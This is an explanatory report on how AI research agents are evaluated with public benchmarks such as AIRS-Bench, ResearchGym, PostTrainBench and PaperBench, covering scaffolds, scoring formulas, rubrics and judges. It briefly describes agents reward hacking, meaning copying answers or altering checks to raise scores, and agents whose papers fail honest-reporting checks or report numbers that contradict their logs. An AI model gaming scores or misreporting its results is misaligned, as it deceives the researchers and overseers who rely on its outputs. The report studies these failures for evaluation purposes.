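# Evaluating AI research agents with public benchmarks, and reporting the science they produce

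## Research agents and the parts of a benchmark

A research agent is a system built around a large language model that carries out at least one stage of a scientific study and chooses its own next steps. The stages are picking a question, reading the literature, running experiments, analysing results and writing the paper. Some agents attempt all of them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, used to compare agents with one another or with human researchers. In most benchmarks for research agents, the experiments are programs, often ones that train a machine-learning model, so an agent can run them without a laboratory.

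The definition follows *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems. It requires that "the system, not a human, selects the next action" within a stage, which rules out a chatbot that a scientist steers one question at a time. The boundary is still loose, because the pieces of research can be very small. The taxonomy in *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark based on researchers' real working sessions, includes choosing an evaluation metric, installing a project's software and checking that a dataset is the right one. A headline that research agents succeed or fail means little unless readers know which of these pieces the agents attempted.

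### The model and its scaffold

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To do research, it needs other software that runs the code it writes, returns the results and error messages, keeps a memory of earlier work and prompts it to continue. This software is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the search method and "harness" for the program that runs it, but other papers rarely make this distinction. *AIRS-Bench* also defines an agent as one model plus one scaffold, which is useful because changing either can change the score.

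The scaffold around a model can change its score a lot. Lupidi and colleagues tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 0 is the worst result any agent produced and 1 is the best published human result. The model averaged 0.16 when allowed one attempt per task, and 0.40 with a scaffold that drafted several solutions, repaired the broken ones and kept improving the rest.

That model is old by now, and stronger ones seem to need less help. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, held the model, hardware and time fixed and varied only the scaffold, mostly on tasks from Kaggle, a data-science contest website. By far the largest gain came from giving the model a coding environment, where it could read and write files and run commands. Adding search procedures and teams of sub-agents produced no statistically detectable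 further gain. Their minimal agent, a single long session with a few tools, matched or beat four published scaffolds with every frontier model they tried. One of the elaborate scaffolds came out ahead on average only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and even there the margins of error overlapped. For strong models on contest-style problems, elaborate scaffolding therefore seems to add little beyond basic tools.

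### One task from instructions to score

One of the twenty tasks in AIRS-Bench uses SICK, a dataset of English sentence pairs. The goal is to classify each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The agent has to write code that trains a model to classify the pairs, rather than classify them itself.

The benchmark gives the agent a task environment, which consists of files, data, a computer and a time limit. For SICK, the files include a description of the problem, training sentences with answers, test sentences without answers, and the scoring script. The agent can also build on a set of pretrained models, none newer than 2021. It receives no starter code and no information about the best published result or the method behind it.

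Its budget is 24 hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics chip. *REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026), a benchmark of 100 scientific problems, allows up to 12 hours and supplies a working starter solution to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing credits. A score applies only to the budget it was achieved with, so two agents with different budgets are hard to compare.

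Once the timed run starts, the scaffold prompts the model for several draft programs and runs them. If a program crashes, the scaffold returns the error to the model for repair, and if it works, the scaffold prompts the model for a better version. The agent cannot see the test answers, so it chooses between candidates by measuring their accuracy on a part of the training data that it has set aside. In the run that Lupidi and colleagues describe, the agent's final program trained two existing language models, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, on five different splits of the data, then fitted a simple statistical model to combine their outputs.

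Finally, the agent submits a file of predictions for the test sentences. These sentences are the held-out test set, whose answers the benchmark hides from the agent and uses only for the final score. The scoring script, a type of program called a verifier, compares the file with the true answers. The agent's predictions were 93.1% correct.

Keeping the answers hidden matters because an agent's own measurements flatter it. When Brilliantov and colleagues had an agent make many independent attempts and submit whichever scored best on its own checks, the submission landed 6.8 percentile points below the attempt that was really best on the hidden test. (The percentile here is the share of human contest entries that an attempt beats.)

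Whether 93.1% is good depends on the baseline, the reference result against which the benchmark compares the agent. For SICK, this was the best published figure, 90.5%, from a 2023 paper. The agent made a little over a quarter fewer errors, a real improvement. But the published method used just a single RoBERTa model trained on the dataset, and combining several models is a familiar way to gain extra accuracy. The 93.1% also comes from a successful run. Lupidi and colleagues ran every agent at least ten times per task, and only a little over half of the submissions across all agents were valid.

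To average over tasks with different measures, they convert each result into a normalised score:

normalised score = [f(agent) − f(worst)] ÷ [f(published) − f(worst)], where f(s) = −log₁₀ |s − perfect score|

"Worst" is the lowest score any agent got on the task. The logarithm gives equal weight to each tenfold cut in error, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as one from 99% to 99.9%. For example, if the worst run on SICK had scored 50%, the agent's 93.1% would convert to about 1.19, where 1 means level with the published result. A run that produces no valid submission counts as 0, so an agent that does very well on half its runs and submits nothing valid on the rest gets a middling average.

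The run also produces a trajectory, the full log of the agent's actions, outputs and tool calls. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collects 169 trajectories from machine-learning research tasks. Their median length is 264 commands and more than a million characters. Few people will read a whole trajectory, but it is often the only record of how an agent got its score.

A benchmark is contaminated if its answers are in a model's training data or within the model's reach during the test. AIRS-Bench removes the test answers from the agent's files, but SICK dates from 2014 and is public, so a model may have seen its answers in training. Lupidi and colleagues call their benchmark uncontaminated, but removing answers from the files can't guarantee that.

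The other is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. An agent that found the SICK answers online and copied them into its submission would score 100% without doing any research. Reward hacking is easy to miss. In the *Aligning Autoresearch* collection, the median trajectory contains only one hacked command.

### From the first benchmarks to late 2026

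Automated research is older than language models. Ding and colleagues trace it to the Robot Scientist of 2004, a system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. In 2009, its successor Adam became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Both systems recorded their hypotheses in a form others could audit.

Benchmarks for language-model agents came out in 2023 and 2024. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks including MLAgentBench, in which agents run machine-learning experiments. MLAgentBench was released as a preprint in 2023 and presented at the ICML conference in 2024. Three more benchmarks came out in 2024: MLE-bench, which contains 75 Kaggle contests; CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results from code and data; and RE-Bench, which has seven research-engineering problems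 and includes 71 attempts at them by human experts.

Systems that write whole papers arrived at about the same time. Sakana AI presented its AI Scientist in 2024. In 2025 a second version produced three manuscripts for a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. That year Intology's system Zochi also had a paper accepted at ACL, a major conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript.

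Both kinds of work have since become more common. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. New benchmarks now appear within weeks of each other. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents one from October that covers 11 scientific fields and includes an audit of every trajectory.

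Agents' measured performance depends heavily on the evaluation. Xuan found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol beat established expert solutions on 86% and 81% of REE problems, on average passing the experts within two hours. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined known methods, much as the SICK agent had. A month earlier, in *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on open problems set by working scientists. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for honest reporting. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the nine agents, passed that check on 4 of its 15 papers.

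Other recent evidence is just as uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, relays figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) showing that agents inside the company complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of the harder tasks of writing code that serves models. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills AI research needs are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

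### What researchers disagree about

The same model can look like an expert on one benchmark and an unreliable author on another, and researchers disagree about which result should carry more weight. Some trust tasks that a program can score. Such scores are easy to produce and repeat, and they don't depend on anyone's taste once the benchmark exists. But someone must decide in advance what to measure, and in much research that decision is the hard part. About half of the problems in *Into the Unknown* have no single number to improve. They involve finding out, for example, where a method breaks down or whether a hypothesis holds.

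Lee and colleagues favour grading such work with rubrics, which are lists of specific requirements for an output. Their scientists set the requirements before any agent began, and an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, checked each paper, its code and its logs against the list. This method can be used for questions that have no answer key, but it works only if the list captures what matters and the judge reads accurately.

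Kirgis and colleagues doubt that criteria fixed in advance are enough to evaluate an agent's research, so they turn to human experts. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. Few people could judge it better, since they have spent months on the same problem. But they know a machine wrote the work they are grading, they may prefer their own approach, and the grading takes them days. The study covered two papers. Kirgis and colleagues regard their method as a complement to automatic scoring, and they group rubric-graded benchmarks with program-scored ones because both run without people. The distinction between those two is still useful, because an LLM judge has to interpret what a paragraph means, while a script that compares labels does not.

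People also disagree about how much of a benchmark its makers should publish. Open tasks and trajectories let outsiders rerun the test and catch errors, but later models may train on the published answers, and agents with web access may find them. Lee and colleagues released their code and data. Kirgis and colleagues released logs for one of their two studies. For the other, they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper because the human authors had not yet made their own paper public.

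People also disagree about what scientists owe their readers when an agent has done the work. One answer is a disclosure statement, in which the author describes how AI was used. A more demanding answer is a provenance record, which saves the logs, prompts, code and random seeds (the starting values that make a run repeatable) so that others can check how a result came about. Practice so far falls well short of such a record. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

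## The case for tasks that a program can score

Kirgis and colleagues use human experts to grade agents' research, but they grant that automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. It also measures agents and people the same way. The SICK agent's error rate of 6.9% can be compared directly with the 9.5% of the best published method, while a reviewer's "weak reject" for an agent's paper is hard to compare with other results.

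Scoring by program makes grading cheap, though running an agent can still be expensive. Lupidi and colleagues list costs of about $4 a task on CORE-Bench and $123 a run on RE-Bench. Because scoring adds almost nothing to these costs, a team can repeat each task ten times to find out how much of a result was luck. Few teams could do this if an expert had to spend several days grading each repeat.

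Supporters also distrust the alternatives. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) argues that an agent can win over an LLM judge with superficial novelty, and that LLM judges' grades correlate poorly with how ideas perform in experiments. Its benchmark is therefore built around the scoring scripts of published papers.

### Contests, timed experts and reproductions

The three benchmarks from 2024 each compare agents with people in a different way. The Kaggle contests in MLE-bench come with data, a scoring rule and a leaderboard of human entries, which make it possible to check whether an agent's entry would have earned a medal. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 a system with an elaborate scaffold had reached medal level in up to 47% of the contests. Models have improved a great deal since, so today's best agents would probably do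 better. Developers have used MLE-bench results to redesign their agents.

For RE-Bench, METR had human experts attempt the research-engineering problems. An agent's run lasts eight hours and uses up to six H100 chips. This is the fairest comparison of the three, because people and agents face the same problems under a time limit. It is also the most expensive, which is probably one reason RE-Bench has only seven problems.

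CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published study in computer science, social science or medicine, and two hours to reproduce the findings. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers, and the published numbers serve as the answer key. Getting other people's software to run is a real part of research, but an agent could do it very well without producing any original ideas.

### From published papers to tasks

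Many later benchmarks draw their tasks from research papers, so their makers must first choose the papers. Lupidi and colleagues started from Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best published result on each dataset. They kept datasets that could be downloaded, already had separate training and test portions, and had a best result from 2020 or later.

Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They used GPT-5 to fill in a form for each paper, recording details such as whether the evaluation was objective, whether the code was public and how much graphics memory the experiments needed. They checked 100 forms by hand, used the forms to cut the pool to 90 papers, then assessed those themselves and chose five. The five concern reinforcement learning, continual learning (teaching a model new categories without losing the old ones),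 processing materials-science text, matching images with text, and explaining predictions about time series. They contain 39 sub-tasks in total, usually the same method tried on different datasets.

Next, the builders remove the known solution. AIRS-Bench agents start with no solution code. ResearchGym agents get the paper's datasets, scoring scripts and baselines, but not the method the paper introduced. Removing a method can break the rest of the codebase, so Garikaparthi and colleagues put each one back and confirmed that it came close to its published scores. They also checked that the remaining code ran and contained no hints. During the runs, they blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers and limited searches to material from before October 2024.

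The data need similar care. SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems in AIRS-Bench, stores each problem's equation alongside its answer. Lupidi and colleagues delete both from the test file that the agent sees, because an agent with the equations could calculate the answers without interpreting the problems.

Then someone has to write the verifier. SVAMP's is a few lines of code that convert each prediction and true answer to a whole number and count the matches. Even that involves a choice, since dropping the decimals lets 145.9 count as a match for 145. Scoring a full research project involves many more such choices, and Garikaparthi and colleagues call reliable grading the main bottleneck in adding tasks.

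Besides a verifier, a task has a budget and a human baseline. ResearchGym's main agent gets 12 hours per run, half of what AIRS-Bench allows, and $10 of model use. For the baselines, Lupidi and colleagues looked up each published figure in its paper, confirmed that it used the same measure and test data, and replaced it if they found a better one.

This work left them with about 100 tasks, too many to run often. They used a search algorithm to pick 20 on which every agent's average score stayed within 0.02 of its average on the full set. The 14 agents they tested rank in the same order on the smaller set, but newer agents may not.

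### What it takes to beat a published result

On AIRS-Bench, agents beat the best published result on four tasks and fell short of it on sixteen. Two of the four tasks use the SICK dataset. One is the classification task, and in the other the agent rates how similar two sentences are. On the similarity task, the agent combined three models and raised the correlation with the true ratings from 0.85 to 0.89.

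The other two wins reflect the choice of baseline as much as the agents' ability. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the published 85% came from a 2020 paper. The agent reached 88% with ordinary training of DeBERTa-v3-large, a model released a year after that paper. On a dataset of ride-share demand, the published figure came from a general forecasting model that had never been trained on that dataset. The agent trained a small network on it directly and cut the average error from 1.185 to 1.153. Both results improve on the published figures, but a competent engineer who set out to beat them could probably have done the same.

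Some of the misses are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4 set the SVAMP record of 94.2% with a special prompt. The agents had to build their solution on a single chip, and the models supplied to them dated from 2021 or earlier, though they could download others. Their average normalised score on the task was 0.01. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the sixteen misses are weak evidence of what agents could do in late 2026.

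ResearchGym sets a harder test, because its baselines come from papers that conferences had just honoured. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the strongest method in its starter code in one of 15 runs, and on average completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. The successful run, on explaining time series, also beat the published method overall, but that result depends on averaging the paper's two measures. The agent scored 0.589 against the published method's 0.463 on one measure, but its 0.525 on the other was below both the published method's 0.602 and the 0.573 of a method in its starter code.

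### Putting different measures on one scale

To rank agents across tasks, benchmark makers must combine accuracies, errors and correlations into one number, and their choice of formula affects the ranking. The AIRS-Bench formula, applied earlier to SICK, takes the negative logarithm of a result's distance from a perfect score and rescales it so that the worst run scores 0 and the published record scores 1.

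SVAMP makes a convenient example. A perfect score is 1 and the record is 0.942. Suppose that the worst run got nothing right. Then:

- f(worst) = −log₁₀(1) = 0
- f(published) = −log₁₀(0.058) ≈ 1.237
- for an agent with 80% accuracy, f(agent) = −log₁₀(0.20) ≈ 0.699
- normalised score = (0.699 − 0) ÷ (1.237 − 0) ≈ 0.57

Lupidi and colleagues also report a plain linear version, which skips the logarithm. For SVAMP, the two compare as follows:

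| Accuracy | Logarithmic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 94.2% (record) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 97.1% | 1.24 | 1.03 |

On the logarithmic scale, each halving of the error adds 0.24, whether the agent goes from 0% to 50% or from the record to 97.1%. This favors agents that occasionally do very well over agents that are consistently good. Suppose one agent scores 97.1% in one run and 50% in the next, while another scores 80% both times. The erratic agent does better on the logarithmic scale, 0.74 to 0.57, but worse on the linear one, 0.78 to 0.85. Both scales are valid, but the linear one better suits a reader who wants a dependable assistant.

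The zero point is less defensible. It is set by the worst run by any agent in the study, so it depends on which agents are included. If the worst SVAMP run had scored 50% instead of 0%, the normalised score of the agent with 80% accuracy would drop from 0.57 to 0.43. Normalised scores from two studies with different agents are therefore not comparable, even on the same tasks.

Garikaparthi and colleagues use a simpler formula, the agent's score divided by the published one, which has a different weakness. It can look close to human level even when the agent has made things worse. On continual learning, the GPT-5 agent's best run reached 80.4% accuracy against a published 88.0%, a ratio of 0.91, although a method in the starter code already reached 86.8%. To guard against this, they also report how often an agent beats the strongest method it was given, which is more informative.

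### Post-training as a test

PostTrainBench tests agents on post-training, which turns a raw language model that can only continue text into a usable assistant. AI companies do this for every model they release. Rank and colleagues give an agent one of four small raw models, one of seven tests, ten hours on an H100 chip and access to the web. Two of the tests cover mathematics, and the others cover science, coding, creative writing, medical advice and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). The agent has to find its own data and write its own training code. It then hands in a trained model, and the benchmark's software runs that model on the test.

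The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or submit a different model. An LLM judge checks each run's code for violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score. GPT-5-mini also grades the answers on the creative-writing and medical tests. So even a leading example of automatic scoring relies partly on language models' judgement. Researchers have since re-audited the runs.

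To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues give each one this weight, scaled so that the weights add up to 1:

weight = 1 ÷ (official model's score − raw model's score)

The official model is the assistant version that the raw model's developer released. An agent earns the same reward, about 6.2 points of the final score, for closing the whole gap between the raw and official models on any one test. A point on a competition-mathematics test, where official models gain 27.5 points over raw ones, therefore counts about three times as much as a point on function calling, where they gain 83.5.

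In March 2026 the raw models averaged 7.5% and the official ones 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, brought the raw models to 23.2%. Because the test stayed the same, Rank and colleagues could also measure progress since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025 and reached 9.9%.

Those baselines understate what raw models can do, because the models often put a correct answer in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%, so ten hours of the best agent's work gained only about five points over a better prompt. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily just by fixing formats, but thought that reaching 50% would require real advances in method.

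The official models are also an odd yardstick because their developers spent thousands of GPU hours trying to make them good at everything, while the agent trains for one test at a time. That explains how an agent could bring Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling when Google's own version reaches 67%. This is impressive for ten hours on one chip, but it doesn't mean the agent could have produced Google's model.

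Newer agents have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on automated post-training, includes results for three of the four raw models. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold raised one of them, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. This figure covers only one model, so it isn't directly comparable to the 23.2% average from March, but it suggests that agents now do more than fix formats. Creative writing accounts for the largest share of the remaining gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's model scored 13.6% on it, and the official version scored 49.2%. The agent's model was well ahead of the official version on function calling.

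A shared test also gives developers a common target. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that teams have built to raise PostTrainBench scores. Some organise the search for training data, and others lay out the stages of the work for the agent.

### How runs, failures and budgets reorder agents

A different agent leads AIRS-Bench on each of three measures. On normalised score, gpt-oss-120b with a search scaffold leads with 0.402, barely ahead of two others at 0.400 and 0.391. With the same scaffold, o3-mini has the highest Elo rating, which Lupidi and colleagues calculate from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Code World Model with a step-by-step scaffold made valid submissions most often, 91% of the time, but came fifth on normalised score.

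Failed runs count as zero, so they have a large effect on the average score. The search scaffold raised gpt-oss-120b's average from 0.16 to 0.40, and its share of valid submissions from 32.5% to 80%. Dividing each average by the share of valid submissions gives the average among valid runs, which is about 0.50 in both cases. Much of the scaffold's benefit therefore seems to have come from producing valid submissions more often. The comparison is rough, since the single-attempt agent probably succeeded mostly on easier tasks.

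In ResearchGym, the gap between two commercial agents comes mostly from counting failures as zero. Codex with GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62 and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24. Claude Code had no valid result on three of the five tasks, but it averaged 0.60 on the two it finished, so a table that left out failures would have shown a near tie. Someone who needs a finished result should count the failures. However, a crash over a file format and a bad idea both score zero, even though they need different fixes.

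A single failure can also decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher. In the *TrainExplorer* results for Qwen3-4B, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on four of the seven tests but lost overall, 30.3% to 30.8%, after scoring zero on function calling. Under the benchmark's weights, a score of 7% on that test would have put Kimi K3 ahead.

A ranking based on too few runs is unreliable. The GPT-5 agent's average normalised score on ResearchGym was 0.39 over three runs per task, but 0.76 if only the best of the three counts. On continual learning, its accuracy averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 37.4, so one run would have been almost uninformative. PostTrainBench's top three agents in March scored 23.2%, 21.6% and 21.4%, with standard deviations of 1 to 2.5 points over three runs, so more runs could easily change their order. Many of the agents below them had only one run, because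 covering all 28 pairings of model and test costs up to about $840 in chip rental, plus as much as $910 in model fees.

The time limit can favour one agent over another. Rank and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the ten-hour limit, so a shorter limit would have suited Opus 4.5 better. Longer limits don't always help, though. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each ResearchGym task another 12 hours and $10, but the agent spent most of the extra time and money on retries and did no better.

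The scaffold can matter more than any of this. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one, which is the difference between fifth and nineteenth place in the table. Opus 4.5, by contrast, scored about 17% in both Claude Code and OpenCode.

### Questions without a metric

In all of these benchmarks, people have already chosen the question and the measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues object that this leaves out much of what researchers do. An agent can improve a score step by step, but it can't "hill-climb" its way to a good set of hypotheses or to a decision about what evidence would settle a question. It also can't learn from a rising score that its whole approach has failed and that it should start again.

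The way builders choose tasks supports the objection. Garikaparthi and colleagues' first filter removed more than nine in ten of their candidate papers. That figure overstates how much research lacks a metric, because some papers were removed for having private code or experiments that needed too much hardware. But the filter also excluded surveys, theory and analysis by rule, regardless of quality.

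A fixed metric can also miss a lack of variety in agents' ideas. Garikaparthi and colleagues read the methods from more than 20 runs on continual learning and found the same recipe every time, under different names. Agents can get identical scores whether their ideas are the same or different, so someone has to read the methods to notice the repetition. Success on one set of metrics also doesn't guarantee success on another. ML-Master, which Garikaparthi and colleagues describe as the leading system on MLE-bench, did poorly on their tasks.

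Defenders reply that an agent given a fixed measure still has to choose its own method. A ResearchGym agent knows which number to raise, but it has to form its own hypothesis, design the experiments and drop the idea if it fails. Lupidi and colleagues add that machine learning has advanced largely through competition on shared benchmarks, and that the current crisis in peer review shows the limits of human judgement. These are fair points, but they best support the approach for the part of the field that already competes on benchmarks.

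Another reply is that agents should first show they can carry out a good idea. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this by telling the GPT-5 agent the core idea of each withheld method. On materials-science text, the hint raised the normalised score from 0.49 in the best ordinary run to 0.83. But on that task and on continual learning, the agent got the method working and still scored below the methods in its starter code. On reinforcement learning, its plan described the idea correctly, but the program that should have generated extra training data never produced any, and the agent did not fix it. Testing whether such an agent can choose good questions seems premature. The argument is weaker for newer agents, because the ones that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 completed all the engineering without human help, and the experts still rejected both papers.

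## The case for grading against rubrics

Even when a study has no number to improve, a specialist can judge whether it is sound, largely by checking specific things, such as whether the researchers ran the comparison they describe, whether they repeated it often enough, and whether the numbers in the text match the logs. A rubric lists these checks so that a grader can go through them one at a time.

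Grading by program can limit what a benchmark tests. *BixBench3* (2026), which tests agents on computational biology, grades their output files automatically, so each prompt has to name the method of analysis. Otherwise an agent could choose another valid method and score badly because its numbers were in a different format or on a different scale. The benchmark therefore can't test whether an agent would pick a sensible analysis on its own. A rubric can leave that choice open if its requirements describe what the study has to establish rather than the steps to take.

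Rubrics also give credit for unfinished work. An agent whose program crashed at the last step can still earn the points for its design and code, whereas a scoring script would give it zero.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April of that year, became the model for this kind of grading. Agents received 20 papers that the ICML conference had highlighted in 2024 and had to replicate the experiments from scratch, without looking at the authors' code.

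Each paper has a tree of requirements, with a broad goal at the top, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. That goal splits into separate contributions, which split again until an expert who knows the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves. Some leaves require that the agent's code appears to be correct, some that it ran, and some that the results match a finding in the paper. Each tree took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

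A leaf scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 if not. Every larger requirement gets the weighted average of the requirements directly beneath it, and the top score is the submission's score. The weights reflect each requirement's importance to the paper, not its difficulty. The agent never sees the tree. Before grading, the benchmark's software reruns the agent's code on a fresh machine, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent typed in.

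Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues built an LLM judge. It grades each leaf separately, using the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files from the submission. To test the judge, they graded attempts at five papers themselves and compared the verdicts. Their preferred judge model, o3-mini, was right on 83% of leaves on average, compared with about half for guessing. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed leaves, was also 0.83. It cost $66 per paper, while the larger model o1 cost $830 and was only a point better.

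The judge got about one leaf in six wrong. That may be tolerable when a score averages hundreds of leaves and the errors fall in both directions, but it's a bigger problem when one leaf can decide the outcome.

When the benchmark came out, the best agent in the main experiment, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. With a different scaffold that kept the agent from stopping early, o1 scored 24.4%. Researchers who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each.

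Recent PaperBench scores range from about 30% to above 90% because they come from two versions of the test. The highest is 93.0%, which Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported for Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% in the same comparison. Both figures are for Code-Dev, a cheaper version in which the judge grades the code without anyone running it. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the highest published score on the full test, 33.7%, for its system AiScientist, a team of specialised agents running on the open-weight model GLM-5. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 29.5% on the same papers.

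The full-test results date from April, and newer models would probably do better. But newer models are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since o1 with the same scaffold scored 24.4% on the full test in 2025 and 43.4% on Code-Dev. Writing code that looks right is evidently much easier than reproducing a paper's results with it.

Agents in other sciences also do much better on parts of a replication than on the whole. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) has 93 replication tasks in fields from antenna design to robotics, and agents must use each field's specialist software. The ten agents averaged between 28% and 59% on the rubrics. The benchmark counts a score above 90% as a full reproduction. The best agent scored that high on only 13 tasks, and no agent did on 71 of the 93. In physics, the best agent on *PRBench* (2026) scored 34% overall, and no agent completed a reproduction end to end.

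### How one submission can score 91% and still fail

An invented example shows how much a score depends on the rule for combining the checks. Suppose an agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answers become useless. The rubric has three branches: method (weight 0.3), experiments (0.4) and findings (0.3). Each leaf has a share of its branch, and multiplying that share by the branch's weight gives the leaf's share of the total.

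| Requirement | Branch weight × leaf weight | Share of total | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code implements the algorithm | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Noise model matches real hardware | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Agent tested every noise level | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Agent ran twenty repeats per level | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Paper states a noise threshold | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Threshold has a margin of error | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.09 | Yes |
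| Reported numbers match the logs | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.09 | No |

The weights of the six requirements that the agent met add up to 0.91. PaperBench's method would therefore give the submission 91%, and the rule in *PAPERBENCHX* would count it as a full success. But some of the paper's numbers contradict the agent's own logs, and a scientist who noticed that would have little reason to trust the threshold either. In a weighted average, honest reporting counts for only 9%, so an agent that fails it can still score highly by meeting the other requirements.

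Lee and colleagues close this loophole in *Into the Unknown* by putting such requirements in a separate rubric and failing any submission that doesn't meet all of them. The submission in the example would fail, however good the rest of it was.

Strict grading also distorts results, because the chance of failing at least one requirement grows with the length of the list. An agent that meets each requirement with 98% probability, independently of the others, meets all of them about 82% of the time on a list of 10 but only 45% of the time on a list of 40. Similarly, a judge that independently makes a mistake on 2% of the requirements a submission meets will reject more than half of flawless submissions on a list of 40.

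### Open problems from working scientists

*Into the Unknown* asks for studies that nobody has published, unlike a replication task, where the findings are already in print. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. Some are meant to produce a better method, such as reconstructing a function from fewer measurements. Others are meant to answer a question, such as where a theory of crossing laser beams in plasma stops agreeing with simulations.

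Lee and colleagues define each task as a tuple, a fixed list of components:

(P, C, D, T, R_direction, R_integrity)

P is the original paper, C its code and D its data. T is the task specification, and the last two items are the rubrics. The agent receives P, C, D and T, and returns a new paper, the code behind it and its run logs. The specification sets out the research direction, what must stay the same as in the original study, what the agent may change, the conditions for success, the files to submit and the rules of conduct. Every condition in the rubrics also appears in the specification, so an agent can't fail just because it misjudged what the scientist wanted. PaperBench's agents can fail this way, although the papers' authors supply clarifications.

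To write the rubrics, the team asked each scientist for a follow-up that would merit publication if done well, and for the criteria it would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from their answers, and the scientists corrected the drafts line by line, making 112 edits. One draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version requires it on at least four, with half the measurements or fewer on each. Another draft required the software setting "bzeroflag=1". The scientist replaced it with the physical condition it stood for, that an isolated atom has zero energy, which applies whatever software an agent uses.

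Only a specialist would think of corrections like these. Still, 112 edits come to seven or eight per task, which isn't many for documents this detailed. Much of the wording, and perhaps some of the priorities, came from Claude.

A submission has to satisfy three conditions:

- **Integrity (C1):** the work contains no fabrication and no claims that the evidence can't support. This covers the whole integrity rubric.
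- **Completeness (C2):** the agent has handed in everything the specification asks for.
- **Sufficiency (C3):** the study meets the scientist's conditions for success.

For each condition k, the judge's answers give a pass fraction:

p_k = requirements passed in condition k ÷ all requirements in condition k

Under strict grading, a submission is valid only if p_k = 1 on all three conditions. More lenient grading requires only p_k ≥ 0.9. The fraction p_k is unweighted, so a missing log file can lower it as much as a missing result.

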